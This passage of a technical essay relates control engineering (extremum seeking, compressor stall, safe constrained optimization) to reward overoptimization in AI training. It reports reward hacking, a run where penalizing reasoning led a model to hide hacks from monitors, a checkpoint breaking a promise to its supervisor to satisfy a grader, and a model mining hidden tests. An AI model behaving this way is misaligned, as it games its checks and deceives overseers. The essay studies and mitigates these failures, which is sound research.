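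Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a faulty reward model, even after the researchers replaced that model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of entropy. An extremum seeking loop with a constant dither never stops probing, so it would climb back as soon as someone repaired its sensor.

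How often to refresh the reward model is less clear. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward model trained once with one retrained after every 25,600 comparisons and one updated after every 64. The best version, which also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the model trained once achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report that periodic retraining helps more as the interval shrinks. Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite in their setup, where retraining after every 100,000 samples worked better than after 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that each change of reward model disrupts another network, which predicts future rewards and needs time to relearn. Asghari and colleagues simulated their raters with a fixed model, so they tested retraining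 as the policy changed but not as preferences changed.

Refreshing the reward can go beyond retraining it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI system revise the whole scoring procedure every five training steps, including the criteria and the way it combines them. The system proposes several changes, tests them on the same recent answers, and keeps the current procedure if none helps. This addresses both exploitation and a second failure, in which later answers score too similarly for the reward to distinguish between them. In tests on writing and role-play, the method reduced exploitation and gave the best final quality according to three AI judges. However, the system that revises the reward can make mistakes, and the evaluation also relies on AI judgment.

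Human preferences can change even if the policy doesn't. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work that handles this by giving older comparisons exponentially less weight. If a comparison of age s has weight exp(−λs), the average age of the evidence is 1/λ, and if the preferred setting moves at speed v, the estimate lags behind it by v/λ. This lag has the same form as that of an extremum seeking loop and leads to the same kind of trade-off. With 1,000 comparisons a day and λ = 0.01 per day, the evidence is 100 days old on average and is equivalent to about 200,000 equally weighted comparisons. Forgetting ten times faster cuts the lag to a tenth but leaves only a tenth as much evidence. *Controllable AI* also points out that a penalty for moving away from a reference model limits how far the policy moves but does not correct an outdated reward.

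### Systems that change what they are scored on

A deployed model can itself cause the drift. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a framework for this, called performative prediction, in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). The developer retrains on the new data, the new model changes the data again, and the cycle continues. The survey distinguishes this from Goodhart's law because the measure may be perfectly accurate at every moment while the thing it measures moves.

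A recommender system provides a simple example. Let û be the intensity of the content it shows and p the intensity that users prefer. Users' taste partly follows what they see, too slowly to follow the dither but quickly compared with the learning:

p = m + s·û

Here m is their taste when û is zero, and s is the strength of the system's influence. If the system climbs J = −(u − p)², the averaged motion is

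dû/dt = ε·(m + s·û − û)

For s below 1, the system settles at m/(1 − s). With m = 1 and s = 0.5, it settles at 2. Users then get exactly what they prefer and J is at its maximum, but their taste has moved from 1 to 2. Whether V has fallen depends on whether the designer wants to serve users' original taste or their acquired one, and J contains no information about that.

When s = 1, the system never comes to rest. Taste stays m ahead of the recommendations, which grow more intense at the constant speed εm. But J stays at −m², so a dashboard plotting J would show a flat line.

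In performative prediction, a resting point such as m/(1 − s) is called performatively stable, meaning that retraining the model on the data it produces returns the same model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when a model's influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist, or may be very hard to compute. The recommender that had doubled its users' preferred intensity was still stable, because stability requires only that retraining leave the model unchanged.

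The same loop can arise when AI output becomes training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a generator whose output shapes users' preferences, which then determine which outputs are kept to train the next generator. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that such feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, so a short trial before release could miss it.

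In practice a model's influence mixes with changes that would have happened anyway. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study when repeated retraining can keep up with both. In the recommender example, suppose that m also rises at speed v for outside reasons. The system's influence adds to the movement it has to follow, and the lag becomes

v / (ε·(1 − s))

With s = 0.5 the lag is twice what it would be without influence, and with s = 0.9 it is ten times what it would be. If a developer chose the retraining rate from the outside drift alone, the system would therefore lag further behind than planned. Raising ε reduces the lag but doesn't change the resting point m/(1 − s), so retraining more often brings the system to the altered taste sooner.

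## What experiments on AI agents show about proxy and target

It takes experiments to find out how often, and how far, the proxy J and the target V diverge in trained agents. Most later work builds on a 2022 experiment that used the output of a large "gold" reward model as V.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a fixed reward model with 6 billion weights, whose score was V. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. The score of a smaller model was J.

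They raised J in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest J. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the original π₀:

KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the new policy

For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d = √KL, and V set to zero for the original model, the results fitted two formulas:

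best-of-n: V = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: V = d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With both methods, V rises, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak of V at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. V falls back to zero at 2 times the peak d for best-of-n and 2.72 times for reinforcement learning, or 4 and 7.4 times the KL. If best-of-n worked best with 19 candidates, for instance, choosing among about 8,000 would be no better than taking the first answer.

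More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced a policy of 1.2 billion weights with one of 6 billion, the KL at which V peaked and the gap between J and V stayed almost the same. This is some evidence against the view that more capable agents exploit a given proxy more, but both policies were small by current standards. A penalty on KL made no difference to V at any given KL, so in their setup it worked like early stopping.

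The rise and fall resembles that of a controller whose proxy peaks in a different place from its target. The mildest explanation, regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed errors, can't account for the fall, because V would have kept rising. The error must either depend on the answer or not be normally distributed.

The comparison with extremum seeking is weaker for best-of-n sampling, which doesn't follow a slope. An extremum seeking loop with a small dither can't cross a valley in J to reach a distant exploit, but best-of-n can select any answer that the model sometimes gives. The experiment also can't detect errors that the large and small reward models share, because V was also a network's output.

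### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Suppose that V is normally distributed across answers with standard deviation σ, that M is the number of comparisons, and that K is the largest KL the developer allows. Then

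gain in V ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given question. The best of N normal draws lies roughly σ·√(2·log N) above the average, and both limits have this form. A policy within K of the original can do about as well as picking the best of e^K ordinary answers. And M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant, so the data contain no information about the rest.

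The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer were relevant to every question (p = 1), increasing the number from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-weight reward model as V and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. For each amount of data, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest V. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, while a straight line in M fit much worse, at 0.571. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

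Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies roughly doubling the number of candidates. They used V to find each peak in the experiments, which a developer who has only J can't do. They tested selection among existing answers and left policy training and real human preferences to later work.

The ideal proxy in their proofs equals the expected value of V given the data, and optimizing it beyond the data limit is useless but never harmful. A fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured presumably happens because real reward models give some unfamiliar answers higher scores than the evidence justifies.

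### How a rare exploit can take over

A simple model shows how V can rise for a long time before it falls. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(t·J), where t is the amount of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The average of V then changes at the rate

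d(average V)/dt = Cov(V, J)

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model currently gives. For a controller, V rises while the slopes of V and J have the same sign. Here, V rises while V and J are positively correlated among current answers.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Weak answers, with J = 0 and V = 0, make up 60%. Good answers, with J = 1 and V = 1, make up 39%. Exploits, with J = 1.5 and V = −1, make up the remaining 1%.

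| Amount of optimization t | Share of exploits | Average J | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 2.6 | 8% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 58% | 1.29 | −0.17 |

Before training, the correlation between J and V is 0.88. At first, training mostly replaces weak answers with good ones. Once few weak answers remain, it mostly replaces good answers with exploits.

The covariance is also the selection term in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to features of a language model's internal activity during training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, though the size of the change varied. Training can therefore spread an unscored trait that tends to accompany correct answers.

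How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it is at the start. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a share π of answers gains log-weight in each batch in proportion to π·Ā, where Ā is its average advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations. If one of two competing behaviours scores a fixed g standard deviations above the other, its Ā is g·(1 − π), and while it is rare its share grows at a rate proportional to g·π². A behaviour that starts out ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to become common. An exploit could go unnoticed through much of a training run and then spread quickly.

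In the report's test on 318 training runs, starting prevalence and reward advantage together predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than starting prevalence alone.

A trained model has a mixture of behaviours, and its average V can still look good while a harmful behaviour becomes more prevalent. An extremum seeking controller has no equivalent of prevalence. It has one setting at a time, and its speed depends on the slope of J at that setting.

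### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

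If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while hacks it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less, but not that it increased hacking, since the reward for solving tasks may have done that on its own.

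Suppose a successful hack earns h and the penalty for mentioning it is c. An honest failure earns 0, a hack that the model discusses earns h − c, and a silent hack earns h. Silent hacking earns the most for any positive c, so a heavier penalty would not have removed the incentive to hack silently.

This case is close to the controller with an input-dependent error. The measured amount of hacking was the true amount minus whatever the model left out, so training could lower the measurement either by reducing hacking or by making the model leave more out. But a controller doesn't make other gauges less reliable. At CERN, Velotti and colleagues could check the controller's results with 103 monitors outside the loop. In Google's run, the written reasoning would have been the independent check, but training made it less informative.

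### What a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, J and V agree, so a model that tries to do what the developers want behaves and scores the same as one that tries to please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second kind of model reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders.

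They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader is supposed to like, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

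log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive value means that the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents had to describe a conflict between the two, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

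They then tested four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

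| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A developer who saw the late checkpoint only in the second condition would have thought it fairly honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

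In control terms, changing the belief moved the resting point, much as a miscalibrated sensor does. But an extremum seeking controller moves only after its readings change, whereas the late checkpoint changed its behaviour after training on documents alone, without earning any reward under the new rule. Measuring the error e during ordinary operation would not have shown how the model would behave once its beliefs changed.

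The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this null result doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

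One possible cause of the difference is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is probably because a trick that works in only one environment gets less reinforcement when training is spread over many, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it is very unlikely at the start. If variety and the initial probability of reward-seeking are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant from those where it doesn't. If this holds for real models, adding more kinds of tasks can make narrow exploits less rewarding while encouraging a more general one.

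Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during training and tests it on several models and training setups. Such measurements could help researchers test whether variety has this effect outside a toy model.

### Habits that spread beyond the training tasks

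Training a model on one kind of hack can change how it behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding style, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

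A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Training on overt hacks increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Wording the training instructions to permit the hack partly remedied this, which narrowed the difference between what the developers asked for and what they rewarded. In the initial failure, a hack scores higher than an honest attempt, so the peak of the score is again displaced from what the developers want. The spread to other tasks has no parallel in extremum seeking, where a controller that settles at the wrong throttle position on one engine doesn't affect any other engine.

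Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, improved models on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 training steps. The model improved in areas outside its training data and became harder to mislead with prompts that assign it a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on other models, perhaps because they had less room to improve or needed better training data.

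Raising J therefore raised scores that were not part of J. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete-proxy theorem doesn't rule this out, because truthfulness in medicine needn't compete for resources with truthfulness in science. But the alignment tests are also proxies, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model could do well on them by working out what scores well.

### Scores that can't part from the target

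For some tasks, more optimization carries almost none of these risks. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Let V be 1 if an answer is a correct proof of the stated theorem and 0 otherwise, and let J be 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. If the checker works properly, J equals V for every answer, so e is always zero. In the model with three kinds of answer, Cov(V, J) becomes the variance of J, which is never negative, so average V can't fall.

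In best-of-n sampling with a learned reward model, examining 60,000 answers instead of 60 gives more opportunities to find one that the model overrates. If a proof checker is used instead, the extra answers only improve the chance of finding a correct proof. The checker works just as well on proofs unlike anything in the training data, where a learned reward model is least reliable.

The guarantee covers only what the checker checks. Someone has to translate the theorem into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the system may prove something easier than the mathematician intended. The checker also doesn't measure how clearly the proof is explained. The agent must not be able to change the checker or the statement.

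Puzzles and mathematics problems with known answers come close to this ideal. But J matches V only on the task itself, not on other abilities the developers want to keep, such as the everyday reasoning that declined when Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown.

Software tests offer less protection because they try only some of the possible inputs. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that added unrelated text-processing code to its solution because a hidden grading script checked for it. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. A program could still compute the score, but passing the tests was only part of what the developers wanted.

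The problem doesn't necessarily grow with each generation of models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a drop could come from better tests, better training or both. Google's run shows why the detection method also matters, because a count based on explicit acknowledgments of cheating in models' reasoning can fall while cheating increases.

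## What engineers add when the peak of one signal is unsafe

In several of the experiments above, J kept rising after V had begun to fall. A better optimizer would only have reached that point sooner. Engineers address this both by not pushing J as high and by measuring something besides J. A jet engine's compressor needs such measures because the operating point with the best reading is very close to one where the compressor fails.

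### A peak at the edge of stall

An axial compressor raises the pressure of the air on its way to the combustor. The pressure rise depends on the throttle opening and peaks at one setting. According to Krener and Krstić's patent, *Method and apparatus for predicting and stabilizing compressor stall*, an engine that runs at this peak can produce the desired thrust with a smaller compressor.

When the flow drops below its value at the peak, the compressor can go into rotating stall, in which a patch of disturbed air travels around the blades, or into surge, in which the air moves back and forth through the machine. On a test rig at Caltech, a patch of stall grew to full size in about 30 milliseconds, or three turns of the rotor. Control Global's *Discussing an advanced method of control and protection of compressors* gives a similar time for surge, about 0.03 seconds from the point of zero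 slope to full reversal of the flow. An extremum seeking loop learns over many dither cycles, each slower than the plant's response, so it can't correct the flow in time.

Emerson's *Compressor Surge Modeling and Control* (2019) explains why it is risky to run a compressor at its pressure peak. At flows above the peak, pressure falls as flow rises, and this negative slope corrects small disturbances. At the peak, where the slope is zero, a slight drop in flow starts a surge cycle. Emerson therefore advises operators to stay where the slope is clearly negative. An extremum seeking loop settles at the peak, and each cycle of its dither then carries the flow past it.

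Krener and Krstić made the peak safe by adding a fast inner loop that stabilizes stall and surge. A slow outer loop then seeks the maximum pressure. On the Caltech rig, jets of air controlled the stall while the outer loop moved a bleed valve with a dither of 3°. Starting from stall, the loop reached the peak pressure that the researchers had mapped beforehand. *Experimental application of extremum seeking on an axial-flow compressor* (Wang et al., 2000) also presents a design, for a mathematical model, that uses the bleed valve for both stabilization and peak seeking. Even so, the patent recommends peak seeking only in emergencies, when a small increase in pressure may be essential to complete a manoeuvre.

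The inner loop needs measurements that the outer loop doesn't use, and these can also give advance warning. In one set of tests, a quantity that Krener and Krstić computed from eight sensors around the compressor rose about 400 rotor turns before stall. It fell again just before the stall, as noise increased, so a controller that treated lower readings as safer would then have moved the wrong way.

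### Holding a slope instead of a peak

Ariyur and Krstić (2002), in *Slope seeking and application to compressor instability control*, keep the extremum seeking loop but change where it rests. The designer chooses a slope s, and the controller holds the input at which J has that slope. The minimal loop becomes

dû/dt = (ε/a)·[y·sin(ωt) − a·s/2]

and averaging gives

dû/dt ≈ (ε/2)·[J′(û) − s]

For J = −(u − 3)², the slope is 6 − 2u, so with a target slope of s = 1 the loop settles at u = 2.5. J is then 0.25 below its maximum, and a dither of 0.1 keeps the input between 2.4 and 2.6, away from the peak at 3. A compressor is unsafe at inputs below the peak, so its engineer would choose a negative slope, such as s = −1, which makes the loop settle at 3.5. The added constant displaces the loop as the stray sensor oscillation displaced the minimal loop earlier, but here the designer intends it.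 In *Slope seeking*, Ariyur and Krstić (2004) add a stability test and a design procedure, and show near-optimal operation of a simulated compressor.

Slope-seeking also saves energy when a curve flattens out instead of peaking. Henning, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions of adaptive slope-seeking for active flow control*, applied it in a wind tunnel to a blunt body and a simplified car. Beyond a certain strength, more actuation no longer improves the flow. An ordinary loop that starts on this plateau measures no slope, so it stays there and wastes energy. A slope-seeking loop settles just below the plateau. Déda and Wolf (2021), in *Extremum seeking control applied to airfoil trailing-edge noise suppression*, use it for the same reason in simulations of a jet that reduces a wing's noise.

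However, the distance from the peak at a chosen slope depends on how sharply J curves. For J = −k(u − 3)², a loop holding slope s rests s/(2k) from the peak. With s = 1, that distance is 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.05 when k is 10. In the second case, a dither of 0.1 crosses the peak in every cycle. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how sharply J curves and on which side of the peak the danger lies.

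Slope seeking can also correct a proxy that peaks in the wrong place. In the two-peak example, V = −(u − 2)² peaks where J has a slope of 2, so setting s = 2 makes the loop settle at V's peak. But if V were identical to J, the same setting would leave V one unit below its peak, and no rule based on J alone can distinguish the two cases. Since V′ is zero at V's peak, the right value of s is the slope of the error e = J − V at that point, and the designer has to learn it from a source other than J.

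### Climbing up to a measured boundary

If a sensor can measure the danger directly, the controller can use it as a second signal. Williams, Krstić and Scheinker (2023), in *Semi-Global Practical Extremum Seeking with Practical Safety*, assume a measured quantity h that is positive or zero whenever the system is safe. The controller doesn't know the formula for h or for J. They write their method for a minimum. Turned round to seek a maximum, and with exact slopes in place of estimates, it is

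du/dt = ∇J + (∇h/|∇h|²)·max{−∇J·∇h − c·h, 0}

The first term climbs J. The second pushes towards safety, but only when climbing alone would make h shrink faster than the rate c·h. Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇h shows that dh/dt is never below −c·h, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−ct)

A system that starts safe therefore stays safe, and one that starts unsafe, with h negative, moves back towards the boundary at least at that rate.

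Let J = −(u − 3)² again, with inputs above 2.5 unsafe, so that h = 2.5 − u, and let c = 4. The equation reduces to

du/dt = min{6 − 2u, 4·(2.5 − u)}

Up to u = 2 this is ordinary gradient ascent. From there the loop slows down and approaches 2.5 without crossing it. Slope seeking with s = 1 would also stop at 2.5. But if the peak of J later moved to 2, the slope seeker would settle at 1.5, while the safe loop would go to the new peak.

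A real controller has to estimate both slopes by dithering, which weakens the guarantee to

h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−c·k·ω_f·t) + O(δ)

where k is the learning gain and ω_f the speed of the filters. The last term may be negative, so the system may cross the boundary on the way. But for any bounded region of starting points and any sufficiently small δ, some choice of dither, filters and gain keeps the violation to the order of δ. The theorem assumes that J has one best point in the safe region and that h never becomes flat outside it, because a flat h wouldn't show the way back.

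In a simulation with two inputs, every path that entered the safe region stayed there. Tripling c caused some early oscillation, and cutting k to a fifth of its value removed it.

The starting region can be large only if k is small. Because k also affects how fast the safety margin may shrink, the user can't set that rate freely. *Local Practical Safe Extremum Seeking with Assignable Rate of Attractivity* (Williams, Krstić and Scheinker, 2024) lets the user fix the rate, with a violation of order 1/ω_f + 1/ω + a, but only for starts near the safe optimum. *Generalized Multi-Constraint Extremum Seeking* (Williams, Cortés and Scheinker, 2025) handles several unknown constraints at once by solving a small optimization problem at every instant.

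Another design keeps the input strictly inside the safe region. In *Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control*, Wang, McNamee and Nili Ahmadabadi (2026) in effect have the controller climb J + μ·log h, which falls to minus infinity at the boundary. If the dither is small and fast enough, the input never reaches the boundary. The barrier also shifts the point where the input settles. With μ = 0.1, a peak at 3 and a boundary at 3.5, that point is about 2.91. Their proof assumes a quadratic J whose peak is in the safe region, so it doesn't cover an unsafe peak.

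*Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* reports a 2023 test of the method on the Los Alamos accelerator, whose beam power reaches 800 kilowatts, about 80 times that of a welding torch. The controller adjusted three steering magnets near the front of the machine and recovered a safe operating condition. In a simulation of another beam line, the constraint was to keep beam loss low. The 103 monitors that Velotti and colleagues read outside the control loop at CERN could in principle supply such a constraint.

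When the peak of J lies outside the safe region, the controller settles where the measured value of h is zero, so any error in h directly shifts where it settles. If the sensor in the example reads 0.2 too high, the loop settles at 2.7, past the real boundary.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Nobody has a sensor for everything that an AI agent might do wrong. Developers often assume instead that the model behaves tolerably before a round of training, and they penalize departures from that reference policy π₀. Training then maximizes

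average J − β·KL

where KL is again the divergence from π₀ and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is slope seeking in another form. Plot the best attainable J against KL, and training stops where the curve has slope β, because beyond that point another unit of KL adds less than β to J. Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like early stopping fits this picture. Like s, the right β depends on V.

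The penalty assumes that a policy can't gain much J without moving a measurable distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when the reward has a heavy-tailed error. Suppose that under π₀ the chance of an answer scoring above t is 1/t³. Let a new policy behave like π₀ in 999 cases out of 1,000 and otherwise choose an answer that scores above a million. Such answers had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, yet the KL is only

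0.001·ln(10⁻³/10⁻¹⁸) + 0.999·ln(0.999) ≈ 0.034

while the average J is at least 1,000 or so. If the extreme scores come from errors unrelated to V, then V hardly changes. Raising t further, and choosing those answers with probability 1/√t, sends J to infinity and KL to zero, so no β is large enough to prevent it. With a normally distributed J, a KL of 0.034 allows a gain of at most 0.26 standard deviations.

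Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. A pass-or-fail test rules out the failure these errors cause because its score can't exceed 1, but ordinary exploits are still possible because they only need to score 1.

### Counting situations instead of actions

For an agent that acts over many steps, a small change in its choices can lead to very different situations. For example, suppose a reference policy leaves a room through a one-way door with probability 0.001 at each step, and a new policy does so with probability 0.01. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.014 per step, but after 100 steps the reference policy has left the room in 10% of runs and the new one in 63%.

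Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often each situation occurs (the occupancy measure). Their practical version trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimates the divergence from its output. In every reward-hacking environment they tested, this gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in action probabilities. Results also depended less on the strength of the penalty with χ² divergence than with KL.

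The earlier inequality based on their work treated the true reward as r times the proxy plus a remainder. Treating the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder gives a sharper test of whether V improves:

gain in V ≥ [gain in J − √(1 − r²)·√χ²] / r

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. Maximizing the bracket maximizes a guaranteed improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the corresponding penalty weight as σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A correlation of 0.8 calls for a weight of 0.6σ, and a correlation of 0.3 for 0.95σ.

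The framework counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's. An agent that goes past the peak of V but still ends above its starting level isn't reward hacking by this definition, so the guarantee protects against doing worse than the reference policy but not against ending below the peak.

Its main advantage is that developers can estimate r by checking V on a sample of ordinary behaviour, without knowing V for behaviour the agent hasn't shown yet. But the infinite penalty on anything the reference policy never does rules out new solutions as well as new exploits.

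### Choosing at random from the best answers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits optimization more directly. It starts from a trusted base distribution P over actions, ranks the actions by J, and keeps the highest-ranked ones whose total probability under P is q. It then draws one at random, in proportion to P. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. If actions drawn from P cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 times, regardless of errors in J.

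*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition of a quantilizer that also covers ties, which matter for pass-or-fail rewards. If 40% of answers pass, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from all the passing answers in proportion to P, so the probability of a harmful one rises at most 2.5 times rather than 100 times.

For a single decision, the χ² divergence of a quantilizer is (1 − q)/q, so the inequality above applies to it. The table assumes a normally distributed J and a correlation of 0.8.

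| Share kept, q | Gain in J | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain in V if J and V are jointly normal | Limit on the increase in a rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 3.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 | 100 times |

A designer who knows only the correlation would keep about the best 30%. If the errors were well behaved, keeping the best 1% instead would have more than doubled the gain in V. Because of this kind of loss, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting optimization uniformly would hurt performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

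The guarantee also weakens over a sequence of decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive steps with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is one candidate, but it offers few examples of tasks that people can't do.

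The designer must also choose the cutoff threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. The designer could start with mild optimization and increase it while checking V, but *Embedded Agency* points out that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law is hard to observe at low levels of optimization. An adversary may also wait until testing ends before acting.

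### More reward models, or a different kind of signal

Developers can also train several reward models and score each answer by their average or lowest score. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain exploit. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is one in 100,000, so developers can almost always catch it by using the lowest score. But if the error comes from a mistake raters made in the shared training data, the chance is still 10%.

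Disagreement between the models can indicate the first kind of error but not the second. For example, suppose five proxies have the form −(u − p)², with p equal to 2.8, 2.9, 3, 3.1 and 3.2, and V peaks at u = 2. Both the average and the lowest score peak at u = 3. The five scores differ by only 0.04 at u = 3, compared with 0.8 at u = 2, so a rule that favours agreement would push the agent away from V's peak. An ensemble helps only if the designer has reason to think its members err in different ways. Uncertainty is more useful when it leads to new information about V, as when Asghari and colleagues used it to choose which answers raters should compare.

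A safe extremum seeking controller gets that information from a sensor that measures something other than J. The equivalent for an agent would be a second signal that measures harm and limits training on the first. But training can make the second signal less reliable, as it did with the written reasoning in Google's accidental run, so developers who train against it need a third signal, kept out of training, to check that the second still works.
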